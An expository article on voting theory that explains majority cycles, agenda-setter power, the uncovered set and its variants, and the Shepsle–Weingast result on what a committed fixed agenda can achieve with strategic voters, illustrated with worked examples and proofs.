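# The uncovered set and the power of an agenda setter who commits to a fixed agenda

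## Majority cycles and the power to set the agenda

Majority rule gives a clear answer when there are two policies. When there are more, a committee or legislature usually compares them two at a time, and the result can depend on which pairs come to a vote and in what order. A person who controls the order therefore has some power over the result, even without voting. Voting theorists commonly use the uncovered set, a set of policies defined using only the majority's preferences between pairs, to work out how far that power goes when the voters think ahead.

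A policy x *beats* a policy y when a majority of voters strictly prefers x to y. To avoid ties, suppose that the number of voters is odd and, where the policies form a finite list, that no voter is indifferent between any two of them. Then one policy in every pair beats the other. The policies that beat x make up its *win set*, W(x). A *Condorcet winner* is a policy that beats every other policy, so its win set is empty.

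The name honours the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who noticed that there may be no such policy. Suppose one voter ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above c above a, and the third ranks c above a above b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Theorists call such a loop a majority cycle. It can arise even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters makes up the majority each time.

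Majority cycles are the exception when there are few policies. Osborne (2025) reports in *Models in Political Economy* that, if every possible combination of strict rankings is counted equally, at least 91% of problems with three policies have a Condorcet winner, however many voters there are. With eight policies, this minimum drops to about 58%. These figures are only a benchmark, because real voters do not draw their rankings at random, but they show that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of policies grows.

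When a group has no Condorcet winner, its choice depends on its procedure. Under the *amendment procedure*, the *default* is the policy that stands unless a proposal defeats it. The initial default is the status quo, written x0. Someone makes a proposal, the voters choose between it and the default, and the winner becomes the new default. The default after the last vote takes effect. Osborne notes that the rules of the United States and Canadian legislatures, and of a few in Europe, come close to this procedure, though they often put the status quo at the end of the sequence.

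The *agenda setter* is the person who chooses which proposals come to a vote and in what order. A committee chair or party leader may be one. She can keep a policy off the floor, but she cannot enact one by herself, because every proposal still needs a majority. How much this requirement restrains her depends on how people vote. The simplest assumption is *sincere voting*, in which each voter votes for whichever of the two policies on the floor they prefer and ignores the votes still to come.

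### Four policies and three voters

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what sincere voting allows. There are four policies, w, x, y and z, and so six possible pairwise contests. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks the policies z, w, x, y, voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The setter, who does not vote, ranks them w, x, y, z. The initial default is z, the policy she likes least.

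| Contest | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w against x | w | x | w | w beats x, 2–1 |
| w against y | w | y | y | y beats w, 2–1 |
| w against z | z | z | z | z beats w, 3–0 |
| x against y | x | x | y | x beats y, 2–1 |
| x against z | z | x | z | z beats x, 2–1 |
| y against z | z | y | y | y beats z, 2–1 |

Every policy loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The win sets are W(w) = {y, z}, W(x) = {w, z}, W(y) = {x} and W(z) = {y}. One cycle includes all four policies, in which y beats z, x beats y, w beats x, and z beats w. The same majority relation can arise in a legislature of any larger odd size.

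The setter wants w, but w would lose unanimously if she proposed it against z. She proposes y instead. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, so y becomes the default. She then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. Three sincere majority votes have moved the group from z to w, even though all three voters prefer z.

Each vote moves the outcome up one place in two voters' rankings and down three places in the third voter's. Voter 1 loses at the first vote, voter 3 at the second and voter 2 at the third. Over the three votes, each voter gains one place twice and loses three places once, so she ends up one place worse off even though she always votes for the alternative she prefers.

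The outcome depends on the order of the proposals. If the setter brings the same three in reverse, w and then x both lose to z, y then beats z, and the group ends at y, her third choice. She also has to include y, although she likes it less than x or w, because it is the only policy that beats z. The best she can get is y with one proposal, x with two, and w with three. When voters are sincere, her power comes from the cycle and from having enough rounds to follow it. If there were a Condorcet winner, no later proposal could defeat it once it became the default, so a setter who disliked it could only try to keep it off the floor.

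### Policies as points in a space

Legislatures usually set amounts, often several at once, rather than choosing from a short list. The usual way to describe such choices is the *spatial model*, in which a policy is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the policy she prefers to all others, and in the standard version she prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.

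An agenda setter has little power over the outcome when there is a single issue, such as the size of one budget. The median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner, because she and everyone with a lower ideal point form a majority against any higher proposal, and she and everyone with a higher ideal point form a majority against any lower one.

With a second issue, every policy can usually be beaten by some other policy in a majority vote. Call a line through the plane a median line if no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it. Take any policy x and any median line that misses it, and reflect x across the line. A majority of the voters have ideal points on the line or beyond it, and all of them are closer to a point just short of the reflection than to x, so that point beats x. A policy can therefore be unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This is the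 geometric form of a condition that Charles Plott published in 1967. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) states it in these terms.

Voters' preferences almost never have the symmetry that Plott's condition requires. With three voters, the condition holds only if their ideal points lie on one straight line. With a larger odd number, one voter's ideal point must sit at the centre and the others must balance around it in opposite directions, so a single outlying voter who shifts slightly sideways breaks the condition. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the condition to a continuous spread of voters, where it again requires an exact balance in opposite directions. *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule* (Kramer, 1973) reaches a similar conclusion without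 assuming that voters care only about distance. It shows that when voters have smooth preferences over several issues, even modest differences of taste violate the known conditions for a stable majority choice.

There are exceptions. Osborne shows that four voters in a plane always have at least one point that no other point beats, and that voters who measure distance in city blocks, adding up the gaps on each issue, always have one in two dimensions, though not always in three. These cases depend on an even number of voters or on a particular kind of preference, so they give little reason to expect an unbeaten point in general.

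The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that, in a space of two or more dimensions with distance preferences, if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, then a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. The cycles therefore extend well beyond the moderate policies near the middle. A setter who knows the preferences of sincere voters can start from any status quo and finish at any policy she likes.

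The following example shows how. A council decides how much to change spending on roads and on schools, in millions. Voter 1 wants no change, (0, 0). Voter 2 wants 60 more for roads, (60, 0), and voter 3 wants 60 more for schools, (0, 60). The default is a compromise, (20, 20). The setter wants (50, 50), which every voter likes less than the default. A voter supports a proposal when it is closer to her ideal point than the current policy is. The table gives each voter's distance to the policies in the order they come up.

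| Policy (roads, schools) | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (20, 20) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| Proposal 1: (39, 39) | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 2 and 3 |
| Proposal 2: (39, −38) | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | 1 and 2 |
| Proposal 3: (−37, −38) | 53.0 | 104.2 | 104.8 | 1 and 3 |
| Proposal 4: (50, 50) | 70.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 2 and 3 |

Each of the first three proposals gives two voters a tiny gain and the remaining voter a large loss. After these proposals pass, the default is a deep cut to both services, and voters 2 and 3 gladly accept the setter's favourite to avoid it.

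The general argument is similar. Feld and colleagues show that when no point is unbeaten, every policy loses to some other policy that lies farther from the centre of the voters' distribution. By choosing these steps well, the setter can move the default outward as far as she likes. Once it is so far out that every voter prefers her target, she proposes the target. Distance preferences are not essential either. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to virtually all points under much weaker assumptions, chiefly that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. City-block voters violate the last assumption, because any two of them who want more of everything rank small changes identically. Their stable point in the plane therefore does not contradict the theorem. McKelvey also pointed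 out that an agenda can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some other available one, as happened with the council.

Scholars disagreed from the start about how seriously to take this. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) reported in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that some scholars thought such results ruled out a science of politics altogether, while others were less alarmed. The theorem assumes that the setter knows every voter's preferences and that voters respond to very small differences. Voters 2 and 3, for example, abandon the council's original compromise for a gain of less than half a unit. The setter must also be free to make as many proposals as she needs, however wild, and Feld and colleagues found that moving policy away from the centre typically takes a long or erratic agenda. The chain of majorities still exists, but these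 conditions make the full extent of the setter's power unlikely in practice.

### Voters who look ahead

The most important assumption is that voters vote sincerely. They may have little choice but to do so if the setter reveals her proposals one at a time and they cannot guess what is coming. But if she uses a *fixed agenda*, a list of proposals that she announces before the voting and follows regardless of the results, everyone can see where each vote leads.

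In the four-policy example with the announced list y, x, w, the second vote is between y, the default, and x, the proposal. Voter 2 likes x best, and her sincere vote would give x a majority. But she knows that w comes next and beats x, so if x wins now, the final outcome will be w, her last choice. If y wins now, it will beat w, and the outcome will be y, her second choice. She therefore votes for y, as does voter 3, and the list no longer leads to w.

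This is *strategic voting*, which older papers call sophisticated voting. A voter starts from the last vote, where a sincere vote is best because there are no later votes to anticipate, and works out which policy would win there in each case. She then moves back one vote at a time, always choosing the branch whose final outcome she prefers. Osborne credits Robin Farquharson, whose book on the subject appeared in 1969, with the first game-theoretic analysis of strategic behaviour under agendas.

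Strategic voting does not remove the cycle, because voters' preferences are the same as before, but a setter can no longer count on a majority to take a step whose only purpose is to set up the next. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast asked how much of the power McKelvey had found would survive when voters look ahead. Their paper for the 1981 meeting of the American Political Science Association, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, assumed that everyone involved was fully strategic. The version they published in 1984 gives an exact answer for a setter who commits to a fixed agenda, in terms of the policies that the status quo does not cover.

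## The covering relation and the uncovered set

A policy x *covers* a policy y when x beats y and every policy that beats x also beats y. Equivalently, the win set W(y), which is the set of policies that beat y, contains x and every member of W(x). The *uncovered set* consists of the policies that no other available policy covers.

In the earlier example with four policies, the status quo z covers w, the policy the setter likes best. Only y beats z, and both y and z beat w. This is the only case of covering in the example, so the uncovered set is {x, y, z}.

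Hervé Moulin (1986) credits the idea to Nicholas Miller and Peter Fishburn, who published it independently in 1977. Miller developed it in a 1980 article. As he recalls in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006), that article said that policy x covers policy y when x beats everything that y beats.

Without ties, this is equivalent to comparing win sets. Suppose that everything that beats x also beats y. Then y cannot beat x, because y would then beat itself, so x beats y. Now let z be any policy that y beats. Since z does not beat y, it does not beat x either, so x beats z. Conversely, suppose that x beats everything that y beats. Again y cannot beat x, because x would then beat itself, so x beats y. If z beats x, then x does not beat z, so y does not beat z, so z beats y.

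Covering is also transitive. If x covers y and y covers z, then W(x) lies inside W(y), which lies inside W(z), so everything that beats x also beats z. Since x beats y, it belongs to W(y) and hence to W(z), so x beats z too.

It follows that a finite list of policies always has at least one uncovered member. If we start at any policy and repeatedly move to one that covers it, then by transitivity each policy we reach covers all the earlier ones. We therefore never return to an earlier policy, and because the list is finite, we must stop at one that nothing covers. So every covered policy is covered by an uncovered one. A quick way to find an uncovered policy is to look for the one that beats the most others. If x covers y, then W(x) is smaller than W(y), so nothing can cover a policy with the smallest win set.

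### The two-step principle

Shepsle and Weingast named a simpler test the "two-step principle." A policy x is uncovered exactly when, for every other policy y, either x beats y or x beats some policy z that beats y. The group can therefore move from any other policy to x in at most two majority votes.

To prove the principle, take any two policies x and y. If x beats y, then y does not cover x. If y beats x, then y covers x unless some policy z beats y without beating x. Since there are no ties, x must beat that z. So y fails to cover x exactly when x beats y or beats some policy that beats y. Applying this to every y completes the proof.

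The proof considers one pair of policies at a time, so it also works when a policy is compared only with the default. A policy is *uncovered by the default* when x0 does not cover it, which means that the group can move from x0 to that policy in one or two majority votes. In the four-policy example, the group can get from z to y in one vote and to x in two, but needs three to reach w. Being uncovered by the default is a weaker condition than being uncovered, since some other policy may still cover the one in question.

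*Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks 1985) uses the principle to calculate the uncovered set with a matrix, in an example with five policies. The matrix D has a 1 in row i and column j when xi beats xj, and a 0 otherwise. The entry in row i and column j of D² is the number of policies that xi beats and that beat xj.

| Policy | Beats | Row of D | Row of D² | Row of D + D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
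| x1 | x2, x4, x5 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 1 2 1 1 | 0 2 2 2 2 |
| x2 | x3, x4 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 2 | 1 0 2 1 2 |
| x3 | x1, x5 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 2 0 1 1 | 1 2 0 1 2 |
| x4 | x3, x5 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 2 |
| x5 | x2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 0 |

The 2 in the first row of D², for example, means that x1 has two indirect routes to x3, through x2 and through x4. A policy is uncovered when its row of D + D² has no zeros off the diagonal. Only x5 fails this test. It beats only x2, and x2 does not beat x1, so x5 cannot reach x1 in one or two steps. The win sets confirm this, since x3 is the only policy that beats x1 and it also beats x5. The uncovered set is therefore {x1, x2, x3, x4}.

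Covering depends on which policies are available. If x5 were not on the list, x2 would cover x4, because x1 would be the only policy that beats x2, and x1 also beats x4. With x5 on the list, x4 is uncovered because it beats x5, which beats x2. Deleting the covered policies and applying the test again to those that remain would remove x4, even though Banks found an agenda over all five policies that ends at x4 when voters vote strategically.

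### Between the Condorcet winner and the top cycle

A Condorcet winner covers every other policy because nothing beats it, so it is the only policy in the uncovered set. Conversely, if only one policy is uncovered, it covers all the others and so beats them.

Without a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set has at least three members, and none of them beats all the rest. Moulin proves this by contradiction. Suppose that an uncovered policy a beats every other uncovered policy. Since a is not a Condorcet winner, some policies beat it, and these must all be covered. Let b be one that is uncovered when these policies are compared only with one another. By the two-step principle, b reaches each of the others in at most two steps. Since b beats a, and a beats every policy outside this group, b reaches every policy in at most two steps. So b is uncovered and beats a, which contradicts the assumption.

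The *top cycle* consists of the policies that can reach every other policy through a chain of majority defeats of any length. An uncovered policy needs a chain of only one or two defeats, so the uncovered set lies inside the top cycle, and it can be much smaller. Moulin gives the example of policies numbered from 1 to n, in which each policy beats all those with higher numbers, except that n beats 1. The top cycle contains every policy, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on up to n, which beats 1. But 2 covers every policy from 3 to n − 1, because it beats them all and so does 1, the only policy that beats 2. The uncovered set is {1, 2, n}, no matter how long the list is.

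The uncovered set is not always so small. Take any list of policies without a Condorcet winner and add a copy of each. Let the copies beat one another as the originals do, and let each original beat every copy except its own, to which it loses. Moulin shows that the uncovered set of the enlarged list is exactly the original list. An uncovered set can therefore have any size from three upwards, with any pattern of majority defeats without a Condorcet winner.

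Moulin also gives a reason to prefer the uncovered set to other subsets of the top cycle. His argument concerns rules that choose one or more policies from any list, treat all policies alike, use only the majority preferences between the policies on the list, and choose a Condorcet winner alone when there is one. Suppose that whenever such a rule chooses a policy from each of two lists, it also chooses that policy from the combined list. Then it must choose every uncovered policy. To see why, let x be uncovered. For each policy y that x beats, x is the Condorcet winner of the list {x, y}, so the rule chooses x. For each y that beats x, there is a z that x beats and that beats y. The three form a cycle, so a rule that treats policies alike must choose all of them. Combining these lists gives the full list, so the rule must choose x from it too. The uncovered set itself meets the conditions,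 so it is the smallest choice that does. Someone who rejects the condition about combined lists can still argue for a smaller set.

### Pareto efficiency

A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other policy is better for some voters and worse for none. When voters are never indifferent, a policy y is inefficient only if there is a single policy x that every voter prefers to y. Any majority that prefers a third policy z to x then also prefers z to y, so x covers y. Every uncovered policy is therefore efficient.

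A policy in the top cycle can be Pareto-dominated. In the four-policy example, all three voters prefer z to w, but w belongs to the top cycle because one cycle runs through all four policies. Moulin uses the same rankings with different labels and credits them to Fishburn.

An efficient policy can be covered. If a and b are the only policies and two of three voters prefer a, then a covers b, even though b is the third voter's favourite. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016), in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, proved that a policy is uncovered exactly when the majority preferences alone guarantee that it is efficient. For any pattern of majority preferences, some set of individual rankings produces that pattern and makes every covered policy inefficient. The construction may need extra voters, so the result can fail when the number of voters is fixed.

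### When policies tie

Ties can occur when the number of voters is even or when some voters are indifferent. Whether x and y tie can also depend on the majority rule. Miller contrasts absolute majority rule, under which x beats y only if more than half of all voters prefer x, with relative majority rule, under which x beats y if more voters prefer x than prefer y. If three of seven voters prefer x, two prefer y and two are indifferent, x beats y under relative majority rule but ties with y under absolute majority rule.

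When ties are possible, comparing the policies that beat x and y can give a different result from comparing the policies that x and y beat. Duggan (2011), in his survey *Uncovered Sets*, identifies three main definitions of covering, which he names after the mathematician Donald Gillies, the economist Georges Bordes and McKelvey. For x to cover y, all three require x to beat y, but their other requirements differ, so each has its own version of the two-step principle. In each version, x is uncovered when, for every policy y that beats it, x has one of the routes to y listed in the last column.

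| Version | Further condition for x to cover y | Route from x to a policy y that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies | everything that beats x also beats y | x beats or ties some z, and z beats y |
| Bordes | x beats everything that y beats | x beats some z, and z beats or ties y |
| McKelvey | both of these conditions | either of these routes |

Shepsle and Weingast used the Gillies version in 1984, while Miller's 1980 wording leads to the Bordes version. Miller admits that misprints added to the confusion. In a footnote to his 1980 article, a typing error changed the definition for ties, and his 1983 correction, *The Covering Relation in Tournaments*, was printed without its set-inclusion symbols. He regards McKelvey's version as the most authoritative but points out that some authors who cite McKelvey use one of the other two.

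An example from Duggan shows that the three definitions can give different uncovered sets. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and every other pair ties. Nothing beats a, so a covers b in the Gillies sense, and the Gillies uncovered set is {a, c, d}. Since d beats nothing, c covers d in the Bordes sense, and the Bordes uncovered set is {a, b, c}. McKelvey's version requires both conditions, which neither pair meets, so all four policies are uncovered. For the same reason, the McKelvey set always contains the other two. Duggan also gives an example with six policies in which the Gillies and Bordes sets have no member in common. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) characterises the Bordes and McKelvey sets in the spirit of Moulin's theorem, each as the smallest choice that satisfies a shared consistency condition and some further requirements.

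Duggan adds a stricter relation, deep covering, under which x deeply covers y if everything that beats or ties x also beats y. Because this relation is harder to satisfy, the deep uncovered set contains all the other versions of the uncovered set. He notes that it bounds the outcomes of one class of equilibria in amendment agendas with ties, but it can include inefficient policies. Suppose two voters rank x above y above z, and two others rank z above x above y. Although all four prefer x to y, z ties both x and y, so x does not deeply cover y, and y stays in the set.

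Which version leaves the smallest set depends on the problem. Suppose that three people divide a dollar by majority vote and each cares only about their own share. The division that gives person 1 everything beats no other, since persons 2 and 3 can never prefer it. Any division that beats it therefore covers it in the Bordes sense, but none covers it in the Gillies sense. A division that beats it must give something to both person 2 and person 3. If person 3's share is then split between persons 1 and 2, they both prefer the result, so the new division beats the one it replaces. But it does not beat the division that gives person 1 everything, because only person 2 gets more than under that division. Miller reports Elizabeth Penn's general result for such problems, which is that the Gillies and McKelvey sets contain every efficient division, while the Bordes set contains only those that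 give something to more than half of the people.

The Gillies version is the most selective on average in a problem that *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies. Each of n people receives one of n houses and cares only about their own house. One assignment beats another if more people prefer the first than prefer the second. Ties are common because a person is indifferent between all assignments that give them the same house. For instance, if two people who both prefer house a to house b swap these houses, one gains, one loses and everyone else is indifferent.

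Brandt and colleagues computed the uncovered sets for every case with five people, 9,078,630 after removing symmetric duplicates, and for 1,000 random cases with seven people. The Bordes and McKelvey sets were almost identical, while the Gillies set was smaller on average. They attribute the difference to assignments that nothing beats, which are common when there are few people. Such an assignment covers everything it beats in the Gillies sense. To cover the same assignments in the Bordes sense, it must also beat everything that they beat, and it may only tie some of those. With five people, the most common size of the uncovered set was two out of 120 possible assignments in all three versions. The top cycle narrows the choice much less. With five or more people, it leaves out at most two assignments whenever it has more than two members.

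### Infinite policy spaces

The spatial model has infinitely many policies, so a sequence in which each policy is covered by the next might never end. Suppose everyone prefers a larger budget and the allowed budgets are all amounts below 100. Every budget is then covered by any larger one, and there is always a larger one, so no budget is uncovered.

Duggan shows that the Gillies uncovered set and the McKelvey set that contains it are not empty under two mild conditions. For every x, the policies that beat or tie x must form a closed set, and for at least one x that set must also be compact, which in an ordinary policy space means closed and bounded. The budget example fails the second condition because the budgets that beat or tie x run up to 100 without including it. The main step in the proof takes a sequence of policies, each at least as hard to beat as the one before. The sets of policies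 that beat or tie them are compact and each lies inside the last, so they all share a point. That point is at least as hard to beat as every policy in the sequence, so the search for an uncovered policy can continue from there. For the Bordes version, Duggan also requires that the set of policies that beat or tie x not shrink abruptly as x moves.

The differences between the versions matter less in a policy space than on a finite list with many ties. Miller notes that with an odd number of voters and the usual preferences, the policies that tie x form only a thin boundary between those that beat x and those that x beats. Duggan proves that all three versions coincide when majority preferences are continuous and ties are thin in a suitable sense. He also considers the common practice of computing the set on a finite grid of points. As the grid becomes finer, the computed set may miss some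 uncovered policies, but in the limit it includes no deeply covered ones.

### Even numbers of voters and the core

The *core* is the set of policies that nothing beats. With an odd number of voters and distance preferences, it contains at most one policy, which is a Condorcet winner. To see this, suppose that x is unbeaten but does not beat some other policy y. Then a majority of voters like y at least as much as x, and each of them strictly prefers the midpoint of x and y to x, because it is closer to their ideal point. The midpoint therefore beats x, which is a contradiction. It follows that the core and the uncovered set are the same whenever the core is not empty.

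Gary Cox published a more general version of this result in 1987. He assumed an odd number of voters, apparently only to simplify the exposition, and later authors repeated the result without that condition. But the argument above needs it, because an even number of voters can split equally between x and y, leaving neither with a majority.

Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello (2018), in *The Uncovered Set and the Core*, give a counterexample with four voters whose ideal points are the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The centre, (0, 0), is the only point that no other point beats. It beats (0.5, 0.5) by three votes to one and covers it. It only ties with (0.5, 0), because the two voters on the right prefer that point and the two on the left prefer the centre. The centre therefore does not cover (0.5, 0), and neither does any other point. The uncovered set contains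 every point in the square that the centre does not beat. This set is a cross whose arms widen from the centre towards the middle of each side.

Part of the proof uses the two lines that cross at the centre and divide the square into quarters. No point on these lines beats another point on them, and every point off the lines loses to some point on them. So every point on the lines is uncovered. If some y covered a point x on the lines, y would beat x and so would lie off the lines. Some point z on the lines would then beat y, and by the definition of covering z would also beat x, which is impossible because x and z are both on the lines.

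Bhattacharya and colleagues also prove that, when the number of voters is even and the core is a single point, the uncovered set equals the core only if that point is a Condorcet winner. *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2022) shows that, under standard assumptions, the point is never a Condorcet winner if it lies in the interior of the space and is the ideal point of at most one voter. To beat every other point, it would have to be the best point for at least two voters on every line through it. In a plane, a voter whose ideal point lies elsewhere finds it best on only one such line. Since there are finitely many voters and infinitely many lines, it is the best point for fewer than two voters on some lines.

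## What a fixed agenda can reach when voters look ahead

Shepsle and Weingast studied the amendment procedure with a single setter who commits to a fixed agenda. The status quo x0 must be the first default, but the setter may add any other policies in any order.

The setter knows the voters' preferences, and the voters can predict every contest. Feld and colleagues point out that voters can do this knowing only which policies on the agenda beat which others, without knowing one another's full rankings. Each voter cares only about the policy in force at the end, and no group of voters can make a binding deal.

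Theorists also assume that each voter votes as if hers were the deciding vote. Without this assumption, a voter might support a policy she dislikes when everyone else is voting for it, since her vote would not change the result. Ali and colleagues note that, with strict preferences and a finite number of policies, the outcome is the same without this assumption if the voters announce their votes one after another in a fixed order.

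The result for this model appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in February 1984. Weingast notes in *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981* that the article was the second half of a long paper whose first half he and Shepsle never published. Banks later gave a more compact version of the method for finding the outcome of an agenda, and Ali and colleagues gave a shorter proof of the theorem.

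### Working back from the last vote

Shepsle and Weingast's method finds what strategic voters will do with a given list in one pass, from the last proposal to the status quo. One could also draw a tree of every possible sequence of votes and solve it from the end, but for a list of ten proposals the tree would have more than a thousand final branches.

The method gives each proposal an entry, which is the policy that will finally take effect if that proposal passes. The last proposal has no later rival, so its entry is the proposal itself. The method then works backward one proposal at a time. If a proposal beats every entry made so far, it becomes its own entry. If it loses to any of them, it takes the entry of the next proposal on the agenda. The method treats the status quo last, in the same way, and its entry is the outcome of the whole agenda. Banks calls the list of entries the "sophisticated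 equivalent agenda", because strategic voters reach the same outcome with it as with the original.

This works because when a default d enters a vote, it survives to the end if it beats every entry from that vote onward. Otherwise, the final outcome is the entry for the proposal on the floor, whatever d was. At the last vote, this means the majority chooses between d and the last proposal.

For an earlier vote, suppose the claim holds from the next vote onward. Let e be the entry for the proposal p now on the floor, and let f be the entry for the next proposal. If p passes, the outcome is e. If d stays, the outcome is d when d beats all the later entries, and f when it does not. When d beats them all, the voters are in effect choosing between d and e, so d survives only if it also beats e. When d does not beat them all, they are choosing between f and e. The outcome is then e, because either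 f and e are the same policy, or e is p, which has its own entry only because it beats f. The claim therefore holds for this vote too.

Each entry therefore beats every later entry in the list that differs from it, and the agenda's outcome beats all the other entries.

The five-policy example from Banks's paper illustrates the method. Suppose x1 is the status quo and the setter announces the proposals x2, x4, x3, x5 in that order. The table works backward from x5.

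| Policy | Contests with the entries so far | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| x5, last proposal | none | x5 |
| x3, third proposal | beats x5 | x3 |
| x4, second proposal | beats x3 and x5 | x4 |
| x2, first proposal | beats x4 and x3, loses to x5 | x4 |
| x1, status quo | beats x4 and x5, loses to x3 | x4 |

Strategic voters choose x4. Sincere voters would choose x3, because x1 would beat x2 and x4, then lose to x3, which would beat x5.

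The first vote does not matter to strategic voters, since x4 wins whether they choose x1 or x2. At the second vote, x4 beats x1 even though a majority prefers x1 to x4. Voters foresee that x1 would lose to x3 in the next round, so they are in effect choosing between x4 and x3, and a majority prefers x4.

### The theorem and its proof

Shepsle and Weingast showed that some fixed agenda starting from x0 leads to a policy y exactly when x0 does not cover y. Equivalently, by the two-step principle, y is x0 itself, beats x0, or beats some policy that beats x0.

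One half of the proof is to construct an agenda that ends with y. If y is x0, the setter need not propose anything. If y beats x0, she proposes y alone and it passes. In the remaining case, y loses to x0 but beats some policy z that beats x0. The setter then announces two proposals, y first and z second. In the last vote, z would beat x0 but lose to y, so voters know at the first vote that keeping x0 will lead to z and passing y will lead to y. A majority prefers y to z, so y passes and then defeats z.

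For the other half, suppose that some fixed agenda leads to a policy y other than x0. The status quo did not survive, so it must lose to at least one entry, e. The outcome of an agenda beats every other entry, so either e is y, and y beats x0 directly, or y beats e and e beats x0. In either case x0 does not cover y. Ali and colleagues argue by contradiction. If y could not be reached from x0 in two steps, x0 would beat every policy that could follow from passing a proposal, so no proposal would pass and y could not be the outcome.

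The setter never needs more than two proposals, because a longer list gives her no further outcomes. If the rules call for more rounds, she can repeat z in the extra ones. If there is only one round, she can get only x0 or a policy that beats it. Under sincere voting, by contrast, every additional round can take the group one more step along a cycle.

The proposals also come in the reverse of the order that works with sincere voters. To move sincere voters from x0 to y through z, a setter proposes z first and, once it passes, proposes y. Strategic voters would anticipate y and, if a majority preferred x0 to y, would reject z. If the setter instead proposes y first and then z, voters expect that rejecting y will lead to z, so a majority accepts y and z never takes effect. Some of those who vote for y may prefer x0, but they could not keep x0 by rejecting y.

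This also explains why a chain of three steps fails. Suppose that a beats x0, b beats a, and y beats b, and that no shorter route leads from x0 to y. The setter might hope to make voters accept y by threatening b, and to make that threat credible by putting a at the end of the list. With the list y, b, a, the entry for a is a and the entry for b is b. But y loses to a, since otherwise it would be two steps from x0. The entry for y is therefore b, and the agenda leads to b. Because a, which beats the status quo, stays on the agenda to the end, any policy listed earlier must beat it to pass.

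The proof compares only x0 and the policies on the agenda, so it applies equally to a set of four policies and to points in a space, as long as no two policies on the agenda tie. It also depends on the setter's commitment, because the threat of z works only if voters believe that she will propose it.

### The best agenda in the four-policy example

In the three-voter example, the initial default z covers the setter's favourite, w, so she cannot get w from strategic voters with any fixed agenda. Her second choice, x, beats y, which beats z, so by the theorem she can get x by proposing x and then y.

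At the first vote, the voters look ahead to the second. If z stays, it will lose to y, because voters 2 and 3 prefer y. If x passes, it will beat y, because voters 1 and 2 prefer x. The first vote is thus a choice between y and x, and voters 1 and 2 vote for x. Voter 1 ranks z first among the four policies and x third, but she votes against z because keeping it would lead to y, her last choice.

The table gives the outcome of this agenda and several others, with the result that sincere voting would produce from the same list.

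| Proposals in order | Strategic voters | Sincere voters |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | y |
| y, x | z | x |
| w, y | y | y |
| y, w | y | y |
| w, x | z | z |
| x, w | z | z |
| w, x, y | x | y |
| y, x, w | y | w |

The list y, x, w gives the setter her favourite when voters are sincere but only her third choice when they are strategic. The list y, x is her best two-round agenda with sincere voters, but strategic voters stay at z. They know that y would lose to x in the second round, so choosing y in the first would lead to x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer z to x. The other four orders of the three proposals also end at x, y or z.

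The outcome in this example depends on the assumption that voters cannot make binding deals. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to x, and together they could keep z by voting for it in both rounds. But voter 3 prefers y to z, so in the last round she would gain by breaking her promise and voting for y. Voter 1 foresees this and accepts x. A legislature whose members can rely on one another's promises over several votes, perhaps because they will meet again on other bills, might keep a status quo that they would give up under the theorem's assumptions.

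### When the status quo comes last

In all these agendas, the status quo is part of the first vote. Ali and colleagues use the term *forward agenda* for this arrangement. In a *backward agenda*, the legislature first settles which amendments to make and then holds a final vote between the amended bill and the original status quo. Feld and colleagues call an agenda of this type "standard", because Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires it. (They use "forward moving" for something else, an agenda whose proposals the setter introduces one at a time.)

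Banks describes the usual form under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual of meeting procedure. Voters choose first between an amendment and an amendment to it, then between the winner and the bill, and finally between the surviving version and the status quo. Suppose there is only one amendment and a majority prefers the status quo to the original bill. If the bill defeats the amended version, it will then lose to the status quo. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between the amended bill and the status quo, and the original bill cannot be the outcome.

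This order greatly limits what a setter can do. The final vote is between x0 and one other policy, so the outcome must be x0 or a policy that beats it. Feld and colleagues note that this holds whether voters are strategic or sincere, because everyone votes sincerely at the last vote. The setter cannot use a second proposal to rule out the status quo, since it is still available at the end. She can do no better than to offer only her favorite policy in the win set W(x0).

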